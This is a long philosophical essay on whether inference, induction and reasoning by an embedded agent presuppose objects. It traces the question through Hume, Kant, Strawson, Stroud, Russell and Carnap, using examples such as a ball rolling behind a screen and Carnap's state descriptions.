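# Whether inference, induction and reasoning about an embedded agent must presuppose objects

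## What counts as an object and what it means to presuppose one

An object, in the everyday sense, is a thing that people can point to, count and find again, such as a cup, a dog or a planet. Most ordinary reasoning is about such things, but philosophers disagree over whether reasoning has to be. Some hold that a reasoner needs a notion of distinct, lasting things before it can draw inferences, learn from experience or think of itself as one part of the world among others. Others hold that the notion results from reasoning, or that reasoning could do without it. The dispute goes back to David Hume and Immanuel Kant in the eighteenth century and has since arisen in logic, probability theory, quantum physics, artificial intelligence and the study of infants.

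### One scene described twice

Suppose a fixed camera films a ball rolling along a track, and each frame is a single row of twelve pixels. The ball covers one pixel and moves one pixel to the right per frame, so it lights pixel 1 in frame 1, pixel 2 in frame 2, and so on. A screen blocks the camera's view of the track at pixels 6, 7 and 8.

A scene in which a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out on the far side can also be described in pixel values. Pixels 1 to 5 light up in turn, all pixels stay dark for three frames, and then pixel 9 lights up. Both descriptions support a prediction. We can predict where the ball will be by multiplying its speed by time, or we can use the rule "pixel 9 lights up four frames after pixel 5", which doesn't mention a ball. Using this rule requires memory, since frames 6, 7 and 8 look identical and only frame 8 comes right before a light, but remembering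 when pixel 5 lit up doesn't require a notion of objects.

The ball adds economy, among other things. If balls can also roll at two pixels per frame, the pixel rule needs a second rule beside it (pixel 9 lights up two frames after pixel 5, provided that pixel 3 lit up just before pixel 5). A full-sized picture with many speeds and directions needs many more such rules, whereas "position plus speed times time" covers them all. Part of that economy has little to do with balls, however, because a rule that shifts any moving patch of light by the distance it moved last time is about as short. To follow a patch past the screen, this rule needs unseen values behind the screen, a sort of hidden picture that keeps shifting, but it still needs no item that anyone counts.

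Positing a ball also adds the claim that the ball coming out from behind the screen is the one that went in, which no pixel can confirm. If an assistant behind the screen caught the ball and released an exact duplicate at the right moment, every pixel value would be the same, but the claim would be false. The difference matters to a child who wants her own ball back, but not for predicting pixels.

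### Individuals, countable objects and bodies

The pixel description still involves objects in some sense. Anyone who uses it refers to pixel 5 and pixel 9, makes claims about all twelve pixels, and assumes that pixel 5 in one frame is the same pixel as pixel 5 in the next. The word "object" has several meanings here, and the least demanding one comes from logic.

Logicians call an item an individual, whatever it is like, if a formal language can name it or quantify over it, that is, make claims about some or all such items. Many philosophers use "object" this widely, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Object* documents. Bertrand Russell's 1903 examples of what one can mention included a man, a moment, a number and a chimera. Booij (2021), in *The Things Before Us*, gives three marks of an object: one can quantify over it, it can have properties or stand in relations, and it can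 be the same as another. The number seven and the game of football both qualify, and very little fails. Booij's example of a failure is the sentence "It is freezing". It may also be snowing, but there is no thing that is both freezing and snowing. He then removes this exception by rewording the sentence as a claim about the air temperature. This suggests that a speaker who wants an individual can usually introduce one, though whether the speaker has to is a separate question.

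The logician Gottlob Frege thought the notion of an object too simple to define. One way of developing his view treats being an object as a role in a thought. The thought that the ball is red, which is true or false, divides into a way for a thing to be (red) and a place for whatever is that way. An object is anything that can fill the place. To fill it, an item must be able to recur in other thoughts, so the question of whether an item in one thought is the same as an item in another must have an answer often enough. Inference depends on this, because "the ball is red" and "the ball is rolling" imply that something red is rolling only if the same item fills the place in both premises. On this view, inference presupposes objects, though they need not be solid. If someone says "red here" and "moving here" instead, the location fills the place that the ball did.

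This account leaves open how many objects there are in a scene, because people can divide up the same facts in different ways. Frege noticed that one pile can count as one deck or as fifty-two cards. Philosophers call a term like "card" or "horse" a sortal, which P. F. Strawson defined in 1959 as supplying a principle for distinguishing and counting the items it applies to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals* also gives an older example from Spinoza, in which a man holding a penny and a dollar will not think of the number two until he calls both of them coins. An object in this narrower sense is something we can count and tell apart from other things, and individuation means determining what counts as one item and what counts as two.

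To say that exactly two cards lie on the table is to say that there is a card x there and a card y there, that x is not y, and that every card there is either x or y. This claim involves identity, but only identity at a moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that for physical things it is usually enough that items in the same place at the same time are one and that items in wholly separate places are two. This does not settle whether today's card is the same as yesterday's. Being able to pick a thing out also does not always make counting possible. David Wiggins's example is the Pope's crown, which is made of crowns. Anyone can single out a crown there, but there is no definite answer to how many the Pope has on his head.

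A body is a material object that has a boundary, holds together and persists as it moves. The ball is a body, and so are the dogs and tables that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011) contrasts with numbers, points of space and moments of time. Bodies can be reidentified, which means we can judge that an item we encounter now is the same one we encountered before. Anything that can be reidentified is a lasting object, whether or not it is material.

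A reasoner may need one of these notions without the others. Positions in a list are countable individuals but not bodies. Claps of thunder are countable, but nobody encounters the same clap twice. A householder who thinks "there is water down there" about a cellar does not count the water or give it boundaries, but can still reason well about it, inferring that more rain will add to it and the pump will lower it. Booij would add that every amount of stuff is an object. That may be true, but the householder can switch on the pump without singling out any amount. Conversely, a simple tracking program that stores one position and one speed can follow a body tolerably well, although it cannot count to two or represent the claim that all balls roll.

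### Induction, hypotheses and priors

Inference is the drawing of a conclusion from premises. In a deductive inference, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Induction, in the broad sense used in the encyclopedia article *Induction*, covers every argument whose premises do not guarantee the conclusion but are offered as a good reason to believe it. C. S. Peirce called such arguments "ampliative", which the article explains as meaning that the conclusion may presuppose individuals that the premises do not. The definition therefore involves individuals. So does the oldest form of induction, which *A Survey of Inductive Generalization* (Norton 2002) describes as extending what holds in known instances to all instances. An instance has to be at least an individual, such as the third ball or the tenth frame. It is much less clear that it has to be anything more, since a position in a sequence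 is enough for the prediction "the next frame will be dark too".

Norton's main complaint about this form of induction is that it has no built-in measure of how strong the support is. Probabilities supply one. A hypothesis is a candidate account of how the data come about, and a prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to the hypotheses before seeing the data. Suppose she gives 0.9 to the hypothesis that the ball rolls on behind the screen and 0.1 to the hypothesis that it stops there, and the camera misses a passing ball one time in twenty. In frame 9, pixel 9 is dark. The probability of a dark pixel is 0.05 if the ball rolls on and 1 if it stops. She multiplies each prior by the matching probability, gets 0.045 and 0.1, and divides each by their sum. Her probability that the ball rolls on falls from 0.9 to 0.31.

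The same arithmetic shows how an argument can presuppose objects that no premise mentions. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the camera records. If the reasoner gives nonzero priors only to hypotheses about balls, no film can convince her that she is in a world without them. The hypothesis of the assistant with the duplicate and the hypothesis of a single rolling ball give every picture the same probability, so no film can change the ratio between the two. Whether she thinks the same ball came out therefore depends only on her prior.

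### Four senses of "presuppose"

The sentence "induction presupposes objects" has at least four readings, and evidence against one of them may not touch the rest.

As a logical claim, "inference presupposes objects" means that the inference cannot be stated without objects. Restating the inference without loss in a language that cannot refer to objects would refute the claim. The pixel rule does this for bodies in the case of the rolling ball, but not for individuals, because it names pixels, which are themselves individuals. Anyone who claims a refutation must therefore say which notion of object has been eliminated.

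In a justificatory presupposition, one can state the inference without objects but has no right to rely on it without them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets out the old worry behind this, about what, if anything, justifies inductive beliefs. *Induction and the World*, a chapter of *Nature and Necessity*, contains a claim of this general type, that even inferences to unseen structures, such as atoms, would be incoherent with an ontology (an account of what there is) that rejects what induction presupposes. It would still have to be shown that induction presupposes objects. Norton (2013), in *A Material Dissolution of the Problem of Induction*, argues that particular facts, not a universal schema, license inductive inferences. If he is right, whether an inference presupposes objects should vary with the case. Facts about solid bodies may license the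 prediction about the ball, while facts about rainfall and drainage license the one about the cellar.

Justifying induction by appeal to objects may also be circular. Nelson's *The External World and Induction* (1942) starts from data such as red patches, sounds and pains, and holds that constructing objects from them is a case of induction. A reasoner who gets her objects this way cannot cite them as her reason for trusting induction. A justification of induction that nowhere relies on objects would directly refute the claim that justifying induction requires presupposing them. One example would be a proof, from assumptions about the sequences alone, that a certain method of predicting sequences makes few errors.

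On the practical reading, a reasoner with limited memory and computing power needs objects, even if an unlimited one could do without them. A system that did the same work without objects, using the same memory and computing power, would show this to be false. This is hard to test because someone has to look inside the system to check that it doesn't use objects. A program that receives only pixels may have learned to track balls in some form its makers did not plan.

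Finally, there is the psychological claim that actual learners begin with a notion of objects rather than acquiring it from experience. If a learner starts without the notion and acquires it from what it sees, the claim is false for learners of its kind. Whether the claim is true has little bearing on whether inference logically requires a notion of objects. Infants might be born with expectations about physical bodies merely because these saved their ancestors time, which would not make the expectations indispensable to inference.

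### Agents without a given boundary

An agent is a system that chooses actions. The usual models of rational choice have the agent act on its environment from outside. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about and acts on. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the obstacles to a formal theory of such agents, includes among the difficulties that an agent's model must fit inside the environment it models, and that the agent must reason about itself as another physical system made of parts.

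An engineer chose the twelve pixels that the camera's predictor takes as input, and the predictor's own circuits do not appear in the picture. If the camera is mounted on a robot whose arm pushes the ball, the arm fills some of the pixels, the processor warms the room, and nobody has specified the boundary between the robot and everything else. Individuation, reidentification and counting become problems again, and this time the answers affect what the agent does: whether the robot includes its arm, whether the machine that starts up after tonight's software update is still the one that made today's plan, and whether copying its program to a second robot results in two agents or one agent in two places.

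The limit on the model's size strengthens the practical reading. A model that fits inside the world cannot hold a separate value for every detail of that world, so the agent has to summarise, and lasting objects are an obvious candidate for the summary. Long before anyone wrote about embedded agents, Nelson denied that the distinctions between private and public data, and between internal and external impressions, are given in the data. He held that they are ways of sorting what is given, and that applying them is already induction. On this view, an agent's boundary does not come with its data, even though the data are its own, so the agent has to infer the boundary without presupposing it.

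### Precondition, result or dispensable

One answer is that objects are a precondition of reasoning. Kant argued this for experience and Booij for thought in general, adding that people can reflect on their habit of seeing the world as objects but cannot switch it off. Another is that objects are a useful result, which a reasoner reaches from thinner data because they put the data in order, as in Nelson's constructions. A third is that objects are dispensable. Shamik Dasgupta, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defends this answer for individuals in physics, arguing that they are undetectable and play no role in any physical theory of the past 400 years.

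Anyone who gives the second answer faces the difficulty of saying how little structure the starting data can have. This came up in a discussion of *the thingness of things*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong. One participant maintained that things exist only in people's map of the world. Another asked how a mind could then extract any information unless the world already had some structure. The first replied that an uneven distribution of energy would be enough. That amounts to differences from place to place with nothing yet marked off as a thing, rather like the row of pixels.

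The three answers conflict only if they concern the same notion of object and the same sense of "presuppose". A philosopher could consistently hold that logic can do without individuals, that no creature with a brain of ordinary size could manage without thinking in terms of bodies, and that children have to learn what a body is.

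## Hume, Kant and the argument that experience needs lasting things, 1739 to 1968

In *Of scepticism with regard to the senses*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume tried to explain how a mind could come to believe in lasting objects without presupposing them. Kant argued that nobody could have the experience Hume's explanation starts from without already representing something that lasts. In the 1960s philosophers were still debating newer versions of Kant's argument and how much such arguments can prove.

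### Hume on gaps in perception

Hume began with what he called perceptions, the colours, sounds, feelings and thoughts that are present to a mind. Our perceptions of a thing are often interrupted. When a woman at her desk shuts her eyes, her perception of the desk ends, and when she opens them she has a new perception just like the old one. Yet she believes that the same desk was there all along. Hume wanted to know what causes this belief.

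According to Hume, the senses can't cause our belief that a desk still exists while our eyes are shut, because they give us no information about it then. Reasoning can't cause the belief either. Children hold it without having heard a philosopher's argument for it, and Hume thought that every such argument fails. We can infer the existence of one thing from that of another only if we know that they are cause and effect, and we learn this by repeatedly finding the two together. Nobody has ever found a perception together with an unperceived desk, since only perceptions are present to the mind. Hume therefore concludes that the belief comes from the imagination.

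Hume identified two features of perceptions that lead the imagination to suppose that objects continue to exist unperceived. Many perceptions are constant. The mountains, houses and trees in front of him looked the same whenever he turned back to them. Others are coherent, changing in a regular way. When he returned to his room after an hour, his fire had burned down as much as fires did in an hour when he watched them. The force of these perceptions and our inability to control them don't explain the belief, because a pain is forceful and involuntary too, and nobody thinks that it continues unfelt.

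Hume illustrated coherence with the visit of a porter. He is sitting in his room facing the fire when he hears a noise like a door turning on its hinges, then sees a porter coming towards him. In his experience, only a moving door makes that noise, and nobody reaches an upstairs room without stairs. Both rules would have exceptions if the door and the stairs had stopped existing when he turned away, so he supposes that they still exist. When he gets a letter from a friend two hundred leagues away, he also has to suppose that the sea and continent between them still exist, along with the posts and ferries.

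Hume argued that this inference resembles ordinary induction but goes further. Suppose a man has heard a hundred creaks. He was looking at a door during sixty of them and saw it move each time. The creak and the moving door therefore go together in his perceptions sixty times out of a hundred, and habit alone can't make him expect a closer connection than that. Yet if he believes that a door also moved, unseen, the other forty times, the connection becomes perfect. Hume attributed the difference to a kind of momentum. Once the mind has found some regularity, it keeps extending it until it is as complete as possible, like a galley that glides on after the rowers stop.

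The man could also get a perfect regularity without unseen doors by adopting the rule that a creak comes with the sight of a moving door whenever he is facing the door. He would have to define "facing the door" in terms of perceptions too, such as what he sees after turning his head a certain distance from the fire, and he would need further rules for the stairs and the post. Someone who predicts the rolling ball from pixels is in the same position. The porter's visit therefore supports only the practical sense of "presuppose", in which believing in bodies lets a reasoner use far fewer rules.

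Hume thought coherence was too weak to support the whole belief in bodies, and he relied more on constancy. His explanation depends on his account of identity. Looking at one object at one moment gives us the idea of one thing, and looking at several gives us the idea of a number of things, but neither gives us the idea of sameness, which requires time. "The desk is the same as itself" is informative only if it means that the desk at one moment is the same as the desk at another. For Hume, this is so if the desk exists without change or interruption between the two moments.

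The woman's two perceptions of her desk meet only half of this standard, since they look alike but have a gap between them. Hume claimed that she overlooks the gap because passing from one perception to another just like it feels almost the same as looking steadily at one thing. When the gap is too obvious to overlook, she becomes uneasy, because she is inclined both to call the desk the same and to admit that it went away. She relieves this unease by "feigning a continu'd being" that fills the gap. Her memories of the desk make this fiction vivid, and for Hume, believing something is just having a vivid idea of it.

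This process begins with only perceptions, memories of them and a tendency to confuse similar things, and it produces the notion of a lasting object at the end. If Hume was right, the mind's habits create that notion without presupposing it, and the psychological claim that learners begin with a notion of objects is false. He had no evidence from infants, whom psychologists have since tested. His account still includes individuals, however. The woman's earlier perception of the desk has to be a different item from the later one even though they look exactly alike, so Hume counts perceptions and tells them apart.

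Hume was also unwilling to start from a lasting self. He held that a mind is "nothing but a heap or collection of different perceptions" and that people are wrong to think it stays the same over time. He also thought it absurd to suppose that our senses could distinguish us from external objects. A reasoner of this kind has to work out where it ends and the world begins, as Nelson would argue two centuries later.

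Hume did not think the belief in lasting objects was justified. Pressing one eye with a finger makes everything look double, which suggested to him that perceptions depend on our organs and so can't continue when we stop perceiving. Philosophers who accept this usually say that the lasting things are objects distinct from our perceptions. Hume called their theory a "monstrous offspring" of two opposed principles, and held that nobody would believe it without first believing the ordinary view, which it contradicts. Yet he opened his discussion by saying that the existence of bodies is something "we must take for granted in all our reasonings". In *Identity, Continued Existence, and the External World* (2006), Donald Baxter therefore answers both yes and no to the question of whether Hume believed in bodies.

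Hume went on to describe the belief in bodies as one that people can't give up, though his opening remark sounds like a claim that reasoning presupposes bodies. He predicted that any reader who had come to doubt the belief would hold it again within an hour. But people may be unable to give up a belief even if they have no right to it and their inferences don't need it.

### Kant's argument from time

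Kant distinguished the question of how we come to have a concept from the question of what right we have to use it, as Barry Stroud recalls in *Transcendental Arguments* (1968). Hume's account explains how people come to have the concept of a lasting object, but Kant wanted to show that they are entitled to it. He used a transcendental argument, which starts from something that even a sceptic would grant, such as that we have experience, and tries to show that it would be impossible unless something else were true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments*, whether we can legitimately apply concepts like substance and cause to experience was a more fundamental concern for Kant than refuting sceptics.

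His argument about lasting things is the "First Analogy" of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised in 1787). "Substance" here means whatever lasts while its states change. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Whatever we perceive, we experience as being in time, either at the same time as other things or before or after them.
2. We can't perceive time itself, so we can't read off the date of an event by comparing it with time.
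3. To represent events as having an order in time, we must therefore represent something among the things we perceive as lasting while other things change.
4. Something that lasts while its states change is a substance.
5. So we can experience a change only as a change in the states of a substance that lasts.

The order of our perceptions doesn't settle the order of events. Someone who looks over a house from roof to door sees the roof before the door, although both exist at the same time. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on Kant describe us as tracing a subjective path through an objective world, so we need a way to work out the order of events from the order of our perceptions. Kant thought we could do this only against a background that persists.

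Hume held that time, strictly speaking, involves succession, and that we apply the idea of time to an unchanging object only by imagining that it shares in the changes around it. Kant held that nobody could recognise a succession without something lasting to set it against. If Kant was right, Hume had things the wrong way round, and a woman at her desk whose perceptions are interrupted couldn't notice that one came before the gap and another after it unless she already represented something as lasting through the gap.

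A defender of Hume can point out that some reasoners are given the order of events. The program that predicts the film of the rolling ball receives the frames in order, so it never has to work out from their content which came first. It depends on lasting things, such as the clock in its computer, but it doesn't have to represent the clock. Kant's argument therefore applies only to a reasoner that must work out the order of events from what it perceives. For such a reasoner, the argument supports the logical sense of "presuppose", because the reasoner can't even state that one event came before another without representing something as lasting. That lasting thing could be a fixed grid of pixels whose values change, so it doesn't have to be a body.

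Kant's own conclusion was much stronger. In the 1787 edition, his principle is that substance is permanent through all change and that its quantity in nature neither increases nor decreases. When he restated it at the start of the Second Analogy, his argument about cause and effect, he denied that substance ever comes into being or passes away. Yet the argument from time shows at most that something lasts through each change. It doesn't follow that a single thing lasts through every change, just as the fact that everybody has a mother doesn't imply that one person is everybody's mother.

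Suppose three candles light a cellar overnight. One burns from eight until midnight, another from eleven until four, and the last from three until eight in the morning. Whatever happens during the night, even a candle being lit or going out, happens while some candle stays lit. Because the candles overlap, we can put all the night's events into a single order, though no candle lasts all night. Critics therefore accept, at most, that there must always be something that lasts long enough to overlap with what comes next. The overlaps also keep events from falling into two unconnected times, which Kant thought would happen if substances could begin and end. He could reply that the wax doesn't vanish but turns into gas and smoke. That is true, but people told the time by candles long before chemists discovered it.

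Some philosophers still defend the stronger claim in part. In *An interpretation and defense of the ‘proof’ of the first analogy*, Del Pinal argues for the clause that substance persists through all change, but sets aside the clause about its quantity. The clause about quantity makes Kant's substance more like water, which someone can pump out without counting it, than like a collection of cups and planets.

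Kant also applied his premise about time to the reasoner's knowledge of itself. Schüz (2023), in *Rehabilitating Transcendental Arguments*, restates this argument as follows. I am conscious of my own existence as ordered in time. Any such ordering presupposes something permanent in perception, and this permanent thing can't be within me. So I can order my own existence in time only if I perceive actual things outside me. Hume would have agreed that nothing within is permanent, since he found only a heap of perceptions there, but he would have denied that ordering them requires anything permanent.

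### Strawson on finding things again

P. F. Strawson's *Individuals* (1959) contains a Kantian argument that relies on space as well as time. Strawson thought metaphysics should describe the concepts we can't do without. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, he denied that we are entitled to use these concepts only if we can reduce them to experience as empiricists like Hume conceived of it. So he began with how people actually think.

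People think of the world as a single system in space and time, in which every particular (Strawson's word for an individual thing or event) has a place relative to every other. But everyone's observation of this system has gaps. Suppose a man falls asleep in a hotel room while looking at a lamp, and sees a lamp when he wakes up. If he never counted anything after a gap as the same as something before it, he couldn't say how far this morning's lamp is from last night's. Each stretch of observation would have its own space, unconnected to the others. To think of them as parts of one space, he must sometimes judge that he has found the same thing again. For this he needs what Strawson called "satisfiable and commonly satisfied criteria". *Transcendental Arguments*, a lecture handout by Greenberg, puts this phrase at the centre of the argument.

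Strawson concluded that it is a mistake to doubt whether anything is ever the same after a gap in observation. A sceptic who asks whether this morning's lamp is last night's or a different one assumes a single system of space and time that contains both. We can have such a system only if we accept that some things stay the same across these gaps, which the sceptic rejects.

The hotel guest might try to recognise the place instead of the lamp. Strawson thought places are too much alike for this, and we can tell them apart only by their relations to things. Campbell, in *Objects and Objectivity*, grants that we are much better able to identify places when we can refer to physical things, but maintains that we can identify places without them. A diver in still, murky water who swims ten strokes out and ten strokes back has returned to the same place without recognising anything there. Keeping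 track of his own movements wouldn't help the hotel guest if somebody might have carried him to another room in his sleep.

Strawson's argument supports a conditional logical presupposition. A reasoner with gaps in its observation can't state its belief in a single world unless it counts something it observes now as the same as something it observed before. The argument leaves open whether every reasoner must believe in a single world. Bernard Williams, in *Problems of the Self* (1973), describes the first chapter of *Individuals* as an account of the role of material bodies in our actual thought. A fixed camera that never stops filming has no separate spaces to connect. Strawson also described a simpler way of talking that only reports features, such as rain.

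### A world of sound

Strawson imagined a being that can only hear, to test whether a scheme of lasting particulars could do without bodies and space. Mandik describes the example in *Objectivity Without Space* and calls the being Hero, following Strawson's student Gareth Evans. Hero can easily tell sounds apart. If a C sharp stops and starts again, he has heard two notes of the same pitch. It is harder to see how he could hear the very same note again after a silence, since there seems to be nowhere it could have been in the meantime.

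Strawson gave Hero a substitute for places. A continuous tone, the master sound, accompanies all other sounds and varies in pitch. Hero hears a performance of the *Ode to Joy* at its loudest when the master sound is at C sharp. As the master sound rises, the *Ode* fades and a Bach chorale grows louder, and the change reverses as the master sound sinks back. Hero can now think of the two performances as going on at the same time at different pitches of the master sound. He can count the performance he hears when he returns to a pitch as the one he heard there before, and count identical music at another pitch as a different performance.

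Nothing he hears forces him to do so. Suppose the master sound leaves C sharp for a minute and the *Ode* then resumes a minute further on. Hero can predict this by supposing that the performance continued unheard, but he can also use the rule that music skips ahead by as long as he was away. And, as with the ball behind the screen, he couldn't tell from any sound whether he was hearing the same performance or a perfect copy. Mandik suggests that Strawson could accept this, since Strawson was asking what kind of experience would give Hero a use for the idea of the same sound. If the example works, lasting objects don't have to be bodies, because Hero can find a performance again although it has no surface and can't be picked up.

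Strawson still held that Hero needs at least a stand-in for space. Mandik argues that Hero doesn't even need a scale of pitches. The background could be one of three unrelated noises, a washing machine, a saxophone or a crying baby, and Hero could count the chorale as the same performance whenever the baby accompanies it. Strawson also required space because we must be able to explain why we don't perceive something that exists, and the obvious explanation is that it is elsewhere. He argued that if Hero tried to explain a silence by the failure of his hearing, he couldn't distinguish this from the world's fading away. Mandik replies that he can imagine himself lying unconscious in a dark cellar, where nobody perceives him, without being anywhere other than where he is.

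Evans thought that a being like Hero couldn't have the idea of an unheard sound. To think that the *Ode* continues unheard is to think of it as existing at the same time as the sounds one hears. According to Mandik, Evans held that we get this idea of simultaneity from senses such as sight, which present several separate things at once, and that hearing alone couldn't supply it. Evans also argued that qualities such as colours need a basis in space. An apple in a dark cellar is red only in the sense that it would look red in normal conditions, and it must have some spatial properties that explain why. If Evans was right, the master sound is no substitute for space, and a reasoner must be able to think of things that occupy space before it can think of anything as existing unperceived. The logical presupposition would then extend from lasting items to something much closer to bodies.

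Mandik finds neither argument convincing. If Hero has often heard a honk and a ding separately and one day hears them combined, he can take this to be a honk and a ding at the same time, and Mandik sees no reason to insist that he would hear a new sound. A brown chair can stay brown when nobody sees it, just as a chair made in Switzerland stays Swiss when people stop describing it. Mandik also denies that whatever exists independently of us must be something we could perceive twice. A flash of lightning would have happened without a witness, but nobody can see it twice. A reasoner could therefore believe in an independent world of such flashes, although it would have the hotel guest's problem of connecting what it observed on either side of a gap.

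### Stroud's objection and what survives it

Stroud asked how Strawson could get from a premise about how we think to a conclusion about what exists. A lamp we see this morning may meet our best criteria for being the one we saw last night and still be a replacement. Strawson had not shown that this couldn't happen in every case. Greenberg compares our criteria to those people used in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries to identify witches, which many women met although none was a witch.

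Strawson would need two more premises to conclude that objects continue to exist unperceived. The first is that if we know that something meets our best criteria, we know that objects continue to exist unperceived. The second is that we sometimes do know that something meets them. Stroud argued that the first premise amounts to a verification principle, according to which a claim about unperceived objects makes sense only if we can find out whether it is true. The sceptic says that we can never find out, so anyone entitled to this principle could use it against the sceptic directly and would not need Strawson's reasoning about a single system in space and time.

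The objection also applies to any claim that language would be impossible unless a certain statement S were true. In a passage that Schüz quotes, Stroud says the sceptic can reply that "it is enough to make language possible if we believe that S is true". The hotel guest, for instance, can connect his evening with his morning just as well if he is wrong about the lamp. Greenberg thinks the complaint about verification may not apply to Kant, who started from experience and not from what we can meaningfully say, but thinks the appeal to mere belief does. Applied to the First Analogy, that appeal implies that experiencing change may require only that something seems to last.

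Schüz doubts that Stroud's objection works in general. He points out that it must succeed against every possible transcendental argument, and argues that Stroud could show this only with a transcendental argument of his own, about what it takes to have beliefs about an objective world. Most philosophers have nonetheless retreated to arguments about what we must believe. De Sá Pereira (2022), in *Rejecting the Plea for Modesty*, opposes this retreat and dates it from Strawson's own concession in 1984. D'Oro, in *To Reply, or Not to Reply, That Is the Question*, describes a growing consensus that philosophers have options other than following Kant in refuting the sceptic or Hume in ignoring him.

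The retreat is a serious loss for the justificatory sense of "presuppose", because a reasoner who can't help believing in lasting objects may still have no right to rely on them. That was Hume's position. The loss matters less to a theory of reasoning, which asks what a reasoner has to represent and not what exists. If nobody could think without believing in lasting objects, thought would presuppose them in the logical sense even if there were none. Stroud allowed that such a result would be important. Rudolf Carnap had held that talking about material objects is a policy we choose and could replace, and a proof that we must believe in material objects would refute him. Stroud later called beliefs of this kind invulnerable, as Schüz explains. Nobody could consistently deny them, just as nobody can consistently assert "I believe that it is raining and it is not raining".

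It is doubtful that any of these arguments shows even that a reasoner must believe in lasting objects. Stroud cites David Pears, who described Strawson's results as conditional necessities, which hold only if we are to think and speak as we do now. They don't apply to a reasoner that thinks in some other way. The arguments also leave open the possibility that something less than a belief in lasting objects would be enough. The hotel guest has to connect two stretches of observation, and if Campbell is right, he might do it by recognising a place. Kant's observer needs a fixed background, and the frame of the picture may provide one.

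## Counting instances: inductive logic from Russell to Goodman, 1912 to 1969

Kant and Strawson asked what a reasoner must represent to experience a world at all. Philosophers who worked with modern logic and probability asked the narrower question of how much a run of past cases supports a prediction about the next one. Answering it requires counting cases, and therefore deciding what one case is.

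### Russell's things and events

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell inferred lasting things from data. He considered a cat that he sees only now and then. Its growing hungry in between is odd if it exists only while he sees it, but if it exists all along, he knows from his own experience how it gets hungry. Hume said something similar about his fire, but Russell offered the point as a reason for believing in the cat and not just as a cause of the belief.

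By 1914 Russell preferred to construct things, proposing that a cat or a table is simply the collection of appearances that people ordinarily attribute to it, so nobody has to believe in a further item behind them. Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, credited A. N. Whitehead with showing him what this method could do. Physicists calculate with points, instants and particles of no size, though no modern physicist supposes that nature contains any. Whitehead had shown that one can build structures with the same convenient properties out of an untidy collection of other things.

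Russell built instants out of overlapping events. If we leave space aside, *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) defines an instant as a group of events such that any two overlap and no event outside the group overlaps with them all. Of the three candles that burn in the cellar overnight, the first overlaps with the second and the second with the third, but the first goes out at midnight and the third starts burning at three. This gives two instants, one made of the first and second candles' burning and the other of the second and third's. The first instant is earlier because the first candle goes out before the third starts. Kant had argued that an order in time requires something that lasts. Russell gets the order from events, although he takes as given which events overlap and which come wholly before others.

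Russell applied the same approach to induction in *Human Knowledge* (1948). Alemañ Berenguer's *On the gnoseologic principles of Bertrand Russell* describes the book's principles as those Russell considered fundamental to scientific knowledge. Russell thought he needed them because of a result by the economist J. M. Keynes about when the probability of "all A is B" approaches certainty as more As turn out to be B. According to Russell, Keynes found that the generalisation must have a probability above zero before anyone has seen an instance, and that the chance of meeting only favourable instances if the generalisation is false must shrink towards zero. Counting instances can't supply the initial probability, so Russell intended his principles to do so.

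One of Russell's postulates is that of quasi-permanence. Given any event, it very often happens that at any neighbouring time a very similar event occurs somewhere nearby. Russell wrote that common sense treats the similar event as part of the history of the same person or thing. He thought the truth of this postulate explained why people could use the notions of "person" and "thing" with some success, and why philosophers had long been able to use the notion of substance.

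A ball that covers pixel 4 in one frame and pixel 5 in the next fits the postulate. The assistant's trick with the duplicate also fits, provided he releases the duplicate close to where he caught the original, because each event still has a very similar neighbour. If two balls that look alike collide and separate, each event before the collision has two similar neighbours after it, and the postulate doesn't determine which ball is which.

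Induction still assumes a good deal under this postulate. A reasoner has to tell events apart and count them, since "very often" is a claim about numbers. It also has to know which events are alike and which are near each other. Russell remarked, in discussing another postulate, that causes act at a distance only through intermediate links, that physical space-time is entirely inferred and that the order of events in it depends on causality. A reasoner who used nearness to find causes and causes to find nearness would be reasoning in a circle, unless it could start from some rougher nearness, such as that of two patches in one field of view.

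Russell had a further postulate for inferring things out of the observers' reach. When many people hear the same speech or see the same stars, similarly structured events lie around a centre, and Russell assumed that such events usually originate in an event of the same structure at the centre. The reasoner then infers the speaker, or at least the event of her speaking. Russell's reasoner presupposes events and relations between them in the justificatory sense, because its predictions would be unjustified without his postulates, but it doesn't presuppose bodies.

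### Carnap's states and structures

Three years before Russell's book appeared, Carnap proposed a way to calculate how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis in *On Inductive Logic*. He called the result the degree of confirmation and thought of it as partial implication. If the degree is 3/4, the hypothesis is true in three quarters of the possible cases in which the evidence is true, once someone has decided how much weight each case carries.

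Carnap's languages contain predicates for properties and relations, and individual constants, which are names such as "a" and "b". A state description is a complete list of which individuals have which properties and relations. A structure description leaves out which individual is which. If the language has only properties and no relations, it gives just the number of individuals with each combination of properties. For two individuals and one property F, there are four state descriptions and three structure descriptions.

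| State description | Structure description | Weight if all states are equal | Weight if all structures are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b are both F | two are F | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| a is F, b is not | one is F | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| b is F, a is not | one is F | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| neither is F | none is F | 1/4 | 1/3 |

If we find that a is F, only the first two rows remain. If all states have equal weight, the probability that b is F is then 1/4 divided by 1/2, or 1/2. This is the same as before we looked at a, so we have learned nothing about b. If all structures have equal weight, the probability is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3.

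Carnap gives an example with 101 individuals. If all the states have equal weight, the probability that the last individual is F is 1/2, whether all of the first hundred were F or none were. He therefore gave equal weight to the structures instead (physicists count arrangements of photons the same way, for different reasons). He admitted that nothing in the definition justified this choice, and that it had to be justified by its consequences. For a single property, one consequence is a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If s out of n individuals have been F, the probability that the next one is F is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

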